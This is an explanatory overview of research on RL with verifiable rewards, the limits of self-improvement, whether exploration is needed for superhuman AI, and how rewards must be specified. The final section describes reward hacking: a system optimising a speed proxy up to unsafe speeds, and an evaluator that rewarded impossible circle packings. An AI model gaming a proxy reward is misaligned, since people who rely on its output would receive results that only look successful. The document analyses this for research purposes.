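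The detailed results in Yue and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion. They compared six training algorithms, and on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems all six produced models that slightly beat the base model even at $k=256$. The model trained with GRPO, the algorithm in the table above, fell behind the base model on that set only after further training. These differences amount to a few problems in either direction, so the fall from 69.1 to 63.9 on the new olympiad problems is stronger evidence for a loss of range.

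### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guesser would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts, so a model can get credit for guessing when $k$ is large.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Its main comparison uses DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model that Yue and colleagues found lost its lead over the base model at large $k$. By the stricter measure, the trained model stays ahead of the base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

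Guessing can't explain all the crossings. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found one for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing may still explain much of the base model's apparent lead on AIME. The curves also crossed in programming, but guessing probably explains little of the lead there, because a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

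### Why training narrows the range

RLVR can strengthen only what the model happens to write. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If one attempt in eight is correct, its weight is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, none of them differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success fails all eight attempts 92 per cent of the time.

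Reinforcement learning also favors correct methods that the model already uses often, because they earn reward more often. As these methods become more common, the model tries other correct methods less. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that when a model divides its attempts at a hard problem between a correct approach and a wrong one, training on a small sample can commit it to the wrong one. The paper therefore recommends preserving variety on borderline problems while letting the model settle on one approach to easy ones.

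When Yue and colleagues sampled from the trained model more randomly, so that its answers were as random as the base model's, it did slightly better at large $k$ but still did worse than the base model.

The narrowing may also affect what a model can learn later. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models with one verifier and then another to test whether the first stage limited the second. Safeguards such as penalising departures from an earlier model either preserved only part of the affected range or reduced the gains on the task.

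### Problems the base model never solves

An average over many problems can hide new abilities, because a model may start solving some problems and stop solving others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a model couldn't solve at pass@256 before training. Standard RLVR made some of them solvable, but as training went on, problems the model could no longer solve increasingly offset this gain. Some of these changes must be luck. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so a later success may look like a new ability.

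A second experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by luck. The researchers sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, and used only one group at a time to update the model. Training on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on groups with more successes could lower it. So part of the narrowing seems to come from continued training on problems the model already solves.

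Another possibility is that most RLVR runs are too short. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training with their method, ProRL, expands the range of solvable problems and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. But in the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling up to step 450, so extra steps alone didn't help over that period. They left open whether RLVR on a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model.

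*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest case for a new ability. It used programming tasks that the original model never solved in any of its sampled attempts, so GRPO had no successes to learn from. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, until the model occasionally passed all of them. They then rewarded only complete success. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then jumped. By the end, pass@k was nearly 100 percentage points higher than for the original model.

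*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) objects that reports of new abilities typically depend on restrictive training designs, which guide the model towards known kinds of solution. The partial credit the researchers added did guide this search, but it did so by ranking failed programs, which the original test treated as equal. Nobody had to show the model a working program.

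Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning correctly falls exponentially with its length. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a 100-step solution comes out right about twice in ten billion attempts. The model can already perform every step, but it would almost certainly fail the whole problem at any practical value of $k$. At 99 per cent per step, the solution comes out right 37 per cent of the time. RLVR can make the steps more reliable by training on shorter problems, where the model succeeds often enough to be rewarded, and this improvement then lets it solve longer problems.

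### A theorem about what retraining can reach

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, give the limit on self-improvement a mathematical form. They model a system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass, and retrains on what it has kept. Let $Q_t$ be the distribution from which the system draws its candidates in round $t$. Its support, $\operatorname{supp}(Q_t)$, is the set of candidates with a probability above zero. If retraining never enlarges the support,

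$$\operatorname{supp}(Q_{t+1})\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(Q_t)\quad\text{for all }t,$$

then everything valid that the system ever finds lies in $\operatorname{supp}(Q_0)$, the range it started with. The proof is short. Nothing outside the first support can enter a later one, and the system can't keep what it never generates.

The theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption, which Avestimehr and colleagues do not claim holds for every system. Language models generally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so if "support" means all sequences with nonzero probability, the theorem rules out almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero started with random play, which could in principle produce any legal game, but that does not mean it already knew how to play Go well.

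Avestimehr and colleagues therefore suggest considering the effective support, meaning the candidates a system can generate with non-negligible probability using its available compute. This makes the theorem relevant to language models, but it also assumes the answer to the disputed question. RLVR changes probabilities, and in the 100-step example, improving the steps moves a solution from far outside the effective support to well inside it.

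Tools can also widen the range of solutions a model can reach. A model that runs a program can continue from the program's output, which it might almost never have written unaided. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) likewise argues that a new tool can make new policies reachable. A system that uses search can build a solution in stages, keeping the best of many partial attempts at each stage, and may end up with one the model would hardly ever produce in a single attempt. Retraining the model on such solutions, as AlphaGo Zero did, can then lead it to produce them often.

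Outside feedback is another way past the limit. *MInTRL* (2026) adds occasional corrections to a model's own attempts, which leads to correct solutions that the model would not sample on its own. The corrections have to be sparse because training cannot use a solution that is too improbable under the model's distribution.

A system can also miss solutions that are inside its initial support. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a solution $i$ that the system has accepted and a valid solution $k$ that it has not yet found. If each retraining round favours $i$ by a score of at least $\Delta$, and $\eta$ is the strength of the update, then after $t$ rounds

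$$\frac{Q_t(k)}{Q_t(i)}\le\frac{Q_0(k)}{Q_0(i)}\,e^{-\eta\Delta t}.$$

With $\eta\Delta=0.1$, the odds against the undiscovered solution grow about 22,000-fold in 100 rounds, and the system has a positive probability of never finding it. Pulling every update back toward a fixed base distribution prevents this by keeping each probability within a constant factor of its base value.

Similarly, developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. But when Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty for drift, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constant factor grows as the penalty gets weaker, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing when the penalty is very weak.

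### Models that set their own problems

In the experiments above, people chose the problems. In Absolute Zero (2025), a language model writes short programming tasks and then solves them, and a code interpreter checks the answers. The model gets no reward for setting a task that it always or never solves, much as the teacher in unsupervised environment design avoids tasks that are too easy or impossible. The model improved at mathematics and programming without a training set of human-written problems. R-Zero, a later system, trains one copy of a model to set problems and another to solve them, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

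Absolute Zero runs programs in an interpreter, which shows what they do even when the model doesn't know. R-Zero relies on a vote among the model's own answers, so a mistake the model makes consistently can be counted as correct.

A model can still learn from its own judgement if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls this process sharpening, and finds that one simple form of it is as good as any method can be when the initial model covers good answers well enough. Sun et al. (2026), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how such training levels off. Let $U_s$ be the model's error as a solver and $U_v$ its error as a verifier. Then

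$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,$$

where $E$ depends on the gap $U_s-U_v$. Take the simplest case, in which $E$ equals the gap, and some invented numbers. If the errors start at 1.0 and 0.6, with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, both approach 0.4 and stop there. Once the model judges no better than it solves, it has nothing left to teach itself.

Experiments with feedback loops show similar plateaus. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) reports that code repair, sparse-reward reinforcement learning and another optimisation method all improve rapidly at first, then make smaller and smaller gains. Its tests separate the effect of more rounds from that of outside feedback. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model that improves when trained on its own output, then collapses. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports formal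 results in which self-training without an outside signal degrades a model, but adds that none of these results limits what self-improvement can achieve under human direction.

### What carries over to frontier models

In the open models that researchers have tested, most of the gain from ordinary RLVR appears to come from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Training that concentrates on problems the model fails, or that gives partial credit, can teach the model solutions it could not already find.

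It is much less clear how far this applies to the strongest models. Yue and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters, which wrote one answer and received one mark. They suspect that these models were limited partly because they didn't interact with an environment for longer. Frontier developers can train larger models for longer, with tools and over many steps, but outsiders can't compare the results with the base models, which the companies keep private. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems show that the finished system can find something new, but they don't settle the dispute, because outsiders can't check how often its base model would have found the same solutions.

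Training could lead to discoveries even if it only raises the probability of solutions the model can already produce. FunSearch found its record cap set without retraining its language model, so a model trained on human text can produce results that no human has found. Solutions that depend on a concept nobody has invented may be harder to reach. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that current systems mostly search within concepts and standards of success that people have supplied. A verifier that only marks answers also gives no direct reward for inventing a concept that will prove useful later.

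## Is open-ended exploration the only route to superhuman capability?

The programs that beat the best humans at Go and poker, and the one that found a record cap set, all explored. It doesn't follow that a system has to explore to get that far. People who say it does may be making any of these claims:

- A system must learn from something other than records of what people have done.
- It must also explore, trying things of unknown value in pursuit of a fixed goal.
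- It must explore without a fixed goal and keep finding new things to pursue, as evolution and human science have done.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Calling exploration "open-ended" doesn't show which one someone means, since Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended even though its only objective was to win.

### The case for necessity

Hughes and colleagues argue that a generally superhuman system, one that outdoes people across the board, would have to be capable of open-ended invention, because that is how people accumulate knowledge and technology. They think training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to produce this ability. Novelty depends on what an observer has already seen, so a system must keep adjusting to its own earlier results to keep producing it.

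The best-known argument for the view that exploration is necessary is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which says that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". It gives two reasons. First, in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. Second, human data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from data the agents generate by acting, because that data gets better as the agents do. For example, AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more.

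*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more abstract argument that treats intelligence as search, with learning as a search through possible models of the world and planning as a search through possible futures. If that is right, a system that keeps searching can keep improving as long as it gets more computing power.

Cao and Yang add that searching is not enough if people have supplied the concepts to search with. They call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts the vocabulary gap. Someone had to invent negative numbers before certain sums had answers, and entropy before physicists could state certain regularities. They argue that existing models mostly recombine concepts from their training data.

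### Does surpassing people require endless novelty?

The best human performance at any task is finite, so a system could surpass it on every task, never improve again, and still be superhuman. It would no longer be open-ended by the formal definition, because its later results would be no harder to predict than its earlier ones. The argument from the meaning of "superhuman" shows at most that a system must be able to keep making discoveries for as long as people could have.

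The definition causes another problem for the argument. A system is open-ended only to observers who can learn from its results, so a superhuman system could fail to be open-ended to any human. Hughes and colleagues reply that such a system would be neither safe nor useful, and that nobody should want to build it. That may be true, but it would only show that open-endedness is essential to a superhuman system worth having, not to superhuman capability itself.

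Hughes and colleagues are also more cautious about fixed datasets than their title suggests. They claim only that nobody is likely to be able to collect a dataset sufficient for superhuman capability efficiently in advance. People seldom write down how an idea developed, including the attempts that failed, so existing records are a poor source for learning how to invent. If someone does build a superhuman system, a second system could in principle train on all the data the first one used, without exploring anything. Those data would still have come from exploration by someone or something else.

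Genewein and colleagues also describe a theoretical agent that is as intelligent as possible and doesn't seek novelty for its own sake. They start from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the co-authors, proposed in 2007. In its usual form, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ runs over every environment a computer could simulate, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the policy can expect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments count for more. One that needs ten extra bits counts about a thousandth as much.

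Hutter's agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed and takes the action with the best expected reward over the long run. AIXI gets no exploration bonus. It explores when the knowledge is likely to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring, and stops when it is certain enough.

No computer can run AIXI, which limits what we can conclude from it about real searches. AIXI needs no stepping stones because it can weigh every hypothesis at once, but a real search can consider only a few possibilities and may do better by wandering, as Lehman and Stanley's robots did in their maze. Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better assumptions about where to look. Human data are a rich source of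 such assumptions. So even if intelligence is search, human data may matter as much as exploration.

### Do human data run out, and would it matter?

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. When a model trains on its own unfiltered output, its performance levels off or gets worse. But a model can use search to improve its output before training on it, as AlphaGo Zero did, and simulations can supply new data for as long as someone pays for the computing. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the shortage may slow progress without stopping it.

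All of these remedies take developers beyond copying people, so the shortage of text is a good reason to go beyond copying, but it has little bearing on whether a system needs a fixed goal. Developers have already begun to move in this direction. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to use as much computing as training on general text, or more. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but they cited no measurement, and the claim is hard to check now that leading developers no longer rely on human data alone.

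Their other reason, that human data can't contain what humans don't know, proves less than it seems to. Nobody had written down the record cap set that FunSearch found, but its language model had learned enough from human data to propose useful programs. That data could not show which of the millions of proposals worked, so FunSearch also needed a scoring function.

### How serious is the vocabulary gap?

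Cao and Yang give a test for when a new concept is worth having. Take a family of tasks $F$, and let $L^{B}_{\mathcal L}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a system can find with search budget $B$, using its present concepts $\mathcal L$. If the system finds no solution, the length is infinite. Adding a concept $\pi$ gives a larger vocabulary $\mathcal L'$. The concept must shorten the solutions by more than it costs to define,

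$$L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^{B}_{\mathcal L'}(f)\;<\;\sum_{f\in F}L^{B}_{\mathcal L}(f),$$

and must also bring at least one previously unsolvable task within the budget.

Suppose ten tasks each have a 50-symbol solution. A new concept takes 40 symbols to define and shortens each solution to 20, so the total falls from 500 symbols to 240. The concept seems to pass if it also makes an eleventh task solvable.

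As written, though, the two conditions don't work together. The eleventh task's length was infinite before, so the right-hand side is infinite. Any concept that makes every task solvable then passes, even one that takes a million symbols to define. If a twelfth task stays unsolvable, both sides are infinite and every concept fails. The sums have to leave out tasks that were unsolvable before the concept was added. With that repair, the test expresses what people gain from an idea like "number", which shortens the solutions to many old problems and makes some new ones possible.

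Cao and Yang ask whether a model that has never seen any mathematics, when shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, would invent the concept of number and keep it for later use. They say no current system does this, though they mention a program called DreamCoder as a limited exception. DreamCoder solves programming tasks, turns fragments that recur in its solutions into new functions, and uses those functions on later tasks. But people choose its tasks and programming language, and decide what counts as success.

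AlphaZero may be another exception. The patterns that Schut and colleagues found in its network were harder to express in terms of human games than in terms of its own, and AlphaZero developed them while training only to win. So a system that explores towards a fixed goal can form concepts people don't have, at least in a domain as small as chess. Nobody knows whether this extends to physics or medicine. Cao and Yang's worry is more serious in those fields, because a new concept may prove useful only years later, on problems nobody could state before.

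Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only an agent with experience can connect symbols to physical reality. *From AGI to ASI* calls this hypothesis the abstraction barrier and illustrates it with a thought experiment about a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity. Silver and Sutton offer a similar example, in which an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago explains the physical world through spirits.

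These examples are persuasive about models that only read, but they set too high a standard for superhuman capability. No human of Newton's time could have worked out general relativity either. A model of that period would be superhuman if it reached Newton's laws before Newton did, from the observations available to him. The thought experiment also leaves out telescopes and laboratories. People needed new observations to get from Newton to Einstein, and a model that could make such observations would be exploring.

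### A chess model that beats its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an imitator can beat the people it imitates. It trained small versions of the neural network behind language models on chess games drawn from about a billion human games on the website Lichess. Each model saw only games between players rated no higher than a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models read the moves as text and learned to predict what came next, without ever seeing a board or the rules.

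Zhang and colleagues then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A model lost if it failed five times in a row to write a legal move. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had seen. Under standard rating formulas, a player with a 500-point advantage is expected to score about 95 per cent of the available points. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players whose games it had seen.

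Copying alone can't explain the improvement. If $k$ players contribute equally in every position, a perfect imitator plays each move with the average of their probabilities, and its expected reward is

$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. The improvement comes from sampling at a low temperature, which makes likely moves more likely and unlikely ones rarer. In the form that language models normally use, a move $y$ with probability $p(y)$ gets the new probability

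$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of $\tau=1$ leaves the model's move probabilities unchanged. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always plays the most common move, so it in effect takes a vote among the players.

The next table shows the chance of playing the good move in two invented positions. In one, players find the good move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise make one of four mistakes. In the other, they find it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake.

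| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |

Voting removes mistakes that players make independently and reinforces those they share. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and that the vote removes the blunder. This would also explain why the third model failed. Players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than weaker ones, so there was less for a vote to correct. Random errors may explain why a player is rated 1000 rather than 1500, but they don't explain why a player is rated 1500 rather than 2000.

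A vote can also combine specialists' knowledge. Suppose three experts each know a different field perfectly and guess among ten answers in the other two. Each is right 40 per cent of the time overall. In every field, the right answer has an average probability of 40 per cent across the three experts and each wrong answer less than 7 per cent, so a model that always picks the most likely answer is right every time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) lists this among the ways an imitator can outperform its sources, along with averaging out errors and combining pieces of knowledge that no single expert had put together. It says its framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

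Defenders of exploration can fairly reply that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, as Zhang and colleagues themselves say. Their models reached 1500, the rating a new player starts with. Voting also works against a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. A move people play one time in 10,000 is a thousand times less likely than one they play one time in ten at $\tau=1$, and a million times less likely at $\tau=0.5$. The experiment shows that an imitator can beat its teachers, but it gives no reason to think imitation can beat the best experts at something they all get wrong.

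### AlphaFold learned from measurements

AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, is a stronger counterexample. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. It learned from laboratory measurements that biologists had made over decades, with well over 100,000 protein shapes collected in a public archive. It also trained on some of its own confident predictions, but it ran no experiments and played no games against itself. Genewein and colleagues list it beside AlphaGo as superhuman in a single domain.

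AlphaFold's training resembles imitation, since the program receives an input and adjusts itself towards a recorded answer. But those answers are measurements of nature, so they don't impose the ceiling that comes from copying human judgement. If every biologist were wrong about how some protein folds, a correct measurement would still train AlphaFold to predict the right shape.

People who think exploration is necessary can't easily dismiss AlphaFold as merely narrow, because they often cite AlphaGo as evidence, and AlphaGo is narrow too. A better reply is that thousands of scientists did the exploring for AlphaFold when they chose which proteins to measure and worked out how. This fits the claim by Hughes and colleagues that a sufficient dataset is possible but inefficient to collect. Protein shapes were a fortunate case because the archive already existed and every entry recorded the same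 kind of result. Most questions at the edge of science have no such archive, so someone has to decide what to measure next. AlphaFold shows that the system itself doesn't always have to explore, but not that superhuman capability can spread to new questions without anyone exploring.

### Faster, broader and more numerous

A system could also outperform people without having any ideas that a person couldn't have had. Genewein and colleagues point out that language models can take in several books within seconds and memorise large parts of the internet. Developers can copy a program and everything it has learned, while a human expert takes decades to train. These advantages grow as computing gets cheaper.

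Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work. Ten thousand copies of a human-level system, each running at ten times human speed, would do as much in one year if they coordinated equally well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available for AI, counting gains from more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, they think millions of copies would be possible within a few years of the first human-level system. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence, even though no single copy would be cleverer than a person.

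Learning from text is enough for some tasks. A model that reads ten thousand contracts overnight and finds the unusual clauses does something no lawyer can, and it may have learned to do so from text alone.

Research, however, still requires exploration. Human researchers guess, test and discard ideas, so a million artificial researchers at human level would do the same. They would explore faster than people, but their training would have to include learning how to explore. They also could not speed up steps such as chemical reactions or clinical trials. Copies may share blind spots, and a vote among them would then reinforce a mistake, as it does in the shared-mistake column of the temperature table. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of identical language models can gain from working together. If the abstraction barrier is real, such a group might still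 outperform people through speed and memory, without any new concepts.

### What the evidence supports

The table sets out what each kind of success needed.

| Success | A signal other than human behaviour | Exploration by the system | Exploration without a fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model stronger than the players it copied | No | No | No |
| Superhuman reading speed and breadth of knowledge | No | No | No |
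| AlphaFold | Yes, laboratory measurements | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes, the rules of Go | Yes | No |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Yes, a scoring function | Yes | No |

A system can exceed humans in speed and breadth by learning only from human behaviour. To exceed them in the quality of individual results, it probably needs to learn from something else. Where a system has clearly produced better answers than the best experts, the system, or the search around it, used something other than human opinion to judge which answers were good.

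Exploration towards a fixed goal seems necessary when nobody has the answers yet, as with a new move in Go or a new proof. When the answers can be measured in nature and people have already measured enough of them, training on those measurements can replace exploration. There are far more questions that nobody has answered than archives of measurements like the one for proteins.

Nothing so far shows that a system must explore without a fixed goal, and every entry in the last column is "No". Techniques from open-ended search have helped. AlphaEvolve keeps a varied database of programs, and novelty search solved mazes where a direct search failed. But AlphaEvolve uses that variety to improve a score that a person wrote. The strongest remaining argument for goal-free exploration is about general capability. No one can write one score for all of science, and a system that chose its own questions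 wouldn't need one. No generally superhuman system exists to test this on. Human science is the only large example of the process working, and scientists also have goals, though no single goal covers all of them.

### Where the researchers stand in late 2026

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. But his essay with Sutton describes agents that try to achieve a "specified goal" over months or years, rather than explore without one, and that get their rewards from measured consequences in the world. Silver and Sutton also mention the hypothesis that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence. They expect a small amount of human data to guide a great deal of independent learning, and they think today's technology is a strong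 enough foundation if developers choose the right algorithms.

Sutton made the same case in a 2025 talk in Canada. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the talk as a call to move beyond learning only from human data.

Open-endedness researchers disagree about how much work remains. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that gains from scaling up passive data alone would soon level off and would not lead to superintelligence. They wanted to combine language models with open-ended search, and thought only a few steps might remain. Cao and Yang, writing in July 2026, think there is more left to do. They think systems will need new training objectives that reward useful concepts, a lasting memory to store them, and evaluation methods that change as the concepts do.

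Genewein and colleagues present the case for staying with language models but do not commit to it. A model that predicts a large enough variety of text has to find the patterns that generate it, and in theory such a predictor, with planning added, could approach AIXI. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence this way, but they call the argument incomplete and note that current models are weak at planning and continual learning. They suggest that developers may get there by adding parts to today's systems instead of replacing them.

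The parts they have in mind include reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks (RLVR), search while the model answers, and practice in simulated environments. A developer who expects language models with RLVR to be enough therefore also relies on exploration. The disagreement with Silver and Sutton is about how much of a system's ability should come from human text, and the disagreement with Cao and Yang is about whether a system that explores with human concepts will ever form its own.

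## What must a reward specify when nobody knows the solution?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but someone who starts with 8,051 has to search for the two factors. A designer can therefore reward a system for finding a solution that the designer can check but doesn't know how to find. The programs that surpassed people at Go and circle packing used such checks to guide their learning or search, but most problems have no check as good.

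### How good is the check?

| Kind of check | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and quick | The rules of Go, a proof in Lean | Whether the game or statement is the one people care about |
| Partial | A software test suite | Every input that no test covers |
| Slow or costly | A drug trial | Which of many candidates deserves a trial |
| No existing standard | A new scientific concept | What would count as success |

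A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests drawn at random. Searching makes the problem worse because it produces many programs and keeps the ones that pass, so the faults that survive are those the tests miss.

When checks are slow, people know what success would look like but have to wait to find out whether a candidate achieves it. Cao and Yang give the example of a drug candidate that needs years of trials. AlphaEvolve often tests thousands of candidates on one problem. If each test took a year and a laboratory could run 100 at once, 5,000 tests would take 50 years. Developers would have to train on something faster, such as a simulation of how well a molecule binds to a protein, and save the trials for the best few candidates. The system would then learn from a proxy reward even though a trustworthy test exists.

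Cao and Yang use the term "verifier gap" for the difficulty of judging a new idea whose value may appear only after people have used it. In the hardest cases, the standard that would show its value doesn't exist yet. When Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy to physics in 1865, nobody could have credited him for its use in information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Cao and Yang suggest that systems may need populations of exploring agents that keep apparently useless concepts until a use turns up. Human science works partly like this, because many researchers follow their curiosity in directions that don't look promising. But people remember successes such as entropy and have forgotten most of the ideas that led nowhere. A system with limited memory would still need a rule for what to discard, and that rule would itself be a judgement of value.

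### Why a search needs a better reward than an imitator

Suppose the true value of driving at $v$ kilometres per hour is $v$ up to a speed of 60, and $180-2v$ above it, because accidents become more likely. The designers don't know this formula, so they use speed as the reward. Human drivers on this road keep between 40 and 60, where the reward equals the true value. A system that stays close to human driving will do well with this reward, but one that searches all speeds might settle on 120, where the reward is 120 and the true value is −60.

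*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. In its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation gives designers a reason to trust the proxy for behaviour similar to the base policy's, but a system that explores will go beyond such behaviour.

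Developers can penalise a system for departing from the base policy, as they did with Diplodocus in the game Diplomacy. The penalty for always choosing an action that the base policy chooses with probability $p$ is $\lambda\ln(1/p)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the base policy imitates people, the penalty is $2.3\lambda$ for an action that people choose one time in ten. It would have been $9.2\lambda$ for AlphaGo's Move 37, which AlphaGo estimated a person would play one time in 10,000. So a penalty strong enough to prevent unknown exploits may also prevent the discoveries the search was meant to make.

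People also respect many constraints that nobody states. A taxi company doesn't tell its drivers not to cut across a playground. A system that imitates the drivers would learn to avoid playgrounds from records of their routes, none of which cross one. A system that searches for the fastest route needs the constraint in its reward, its verifier or the set of actions it can take. The specification must therefore include constraints that people leave unstated, and a wider search needs more of them. In circle packing, an evaluator that lacked such checks rewarded impossible arrangements.

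### Can a single number express any goal?

Designers who know exactly what they want must still express it as a reward. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, they always can, because any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal.

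Abel, Dabney and colleagues found goals that no Markov reward can express (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, 2021). A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the agent's current state and action, not on what it did earlier. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do.

A smaller example shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms and fits a red or a blue bulb on each visit, always using the same colour in the same room. Its designer wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't mind which room gets which. Suppose each reward depends only on the room and the colour fitted there, and let $y_R$ and $y_B$ be the rewards for red and blue in the second room. If the first room has red, blue must earn more than red in the second, so $y_B>y_R$. If the first room has blue, red must earn more, so $y_R>y_B$.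 No numbers satisfy both conditions. If the robot remembers the last bulb, though, the reward can depend on whether the two colours differ, which solves the problem.

Abel and colleagues also tested random goals of this type in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the goals had no suitable reward. The researchers provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. In one version, the procedure looks for rewards that make the policies on a designer's list of acceptable ones better than all the others, but someone looking for an unknown solution can't write that list.

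They also show that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for exploration, because a designer who doesn't know which environment an agent will face may be unable to write a suitable reward, even for a perfectly clear goal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds, given a particular reading of its terms. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, and of gambles between histories. The ranking must meet five conditions:

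1. It compares every pair, though it may rank the two as equal.
2. It contains no cycles.
3. If A ranks above B, then a gamble between A and C ranks above the same gamble between B and C.
4. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but never reverses it.

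The first four conditions come from the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a utility $u$, a number for each history, represents the ranking. The fifth lets designers break that utility into rewards for single steps:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is step $t$ followed by history $h$, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the factor in condition 5. The goal of differently coloured bulbs breaks this condition, because a red bulb in one room makes blue the better choice in the other, and a blue bulb makes red better.

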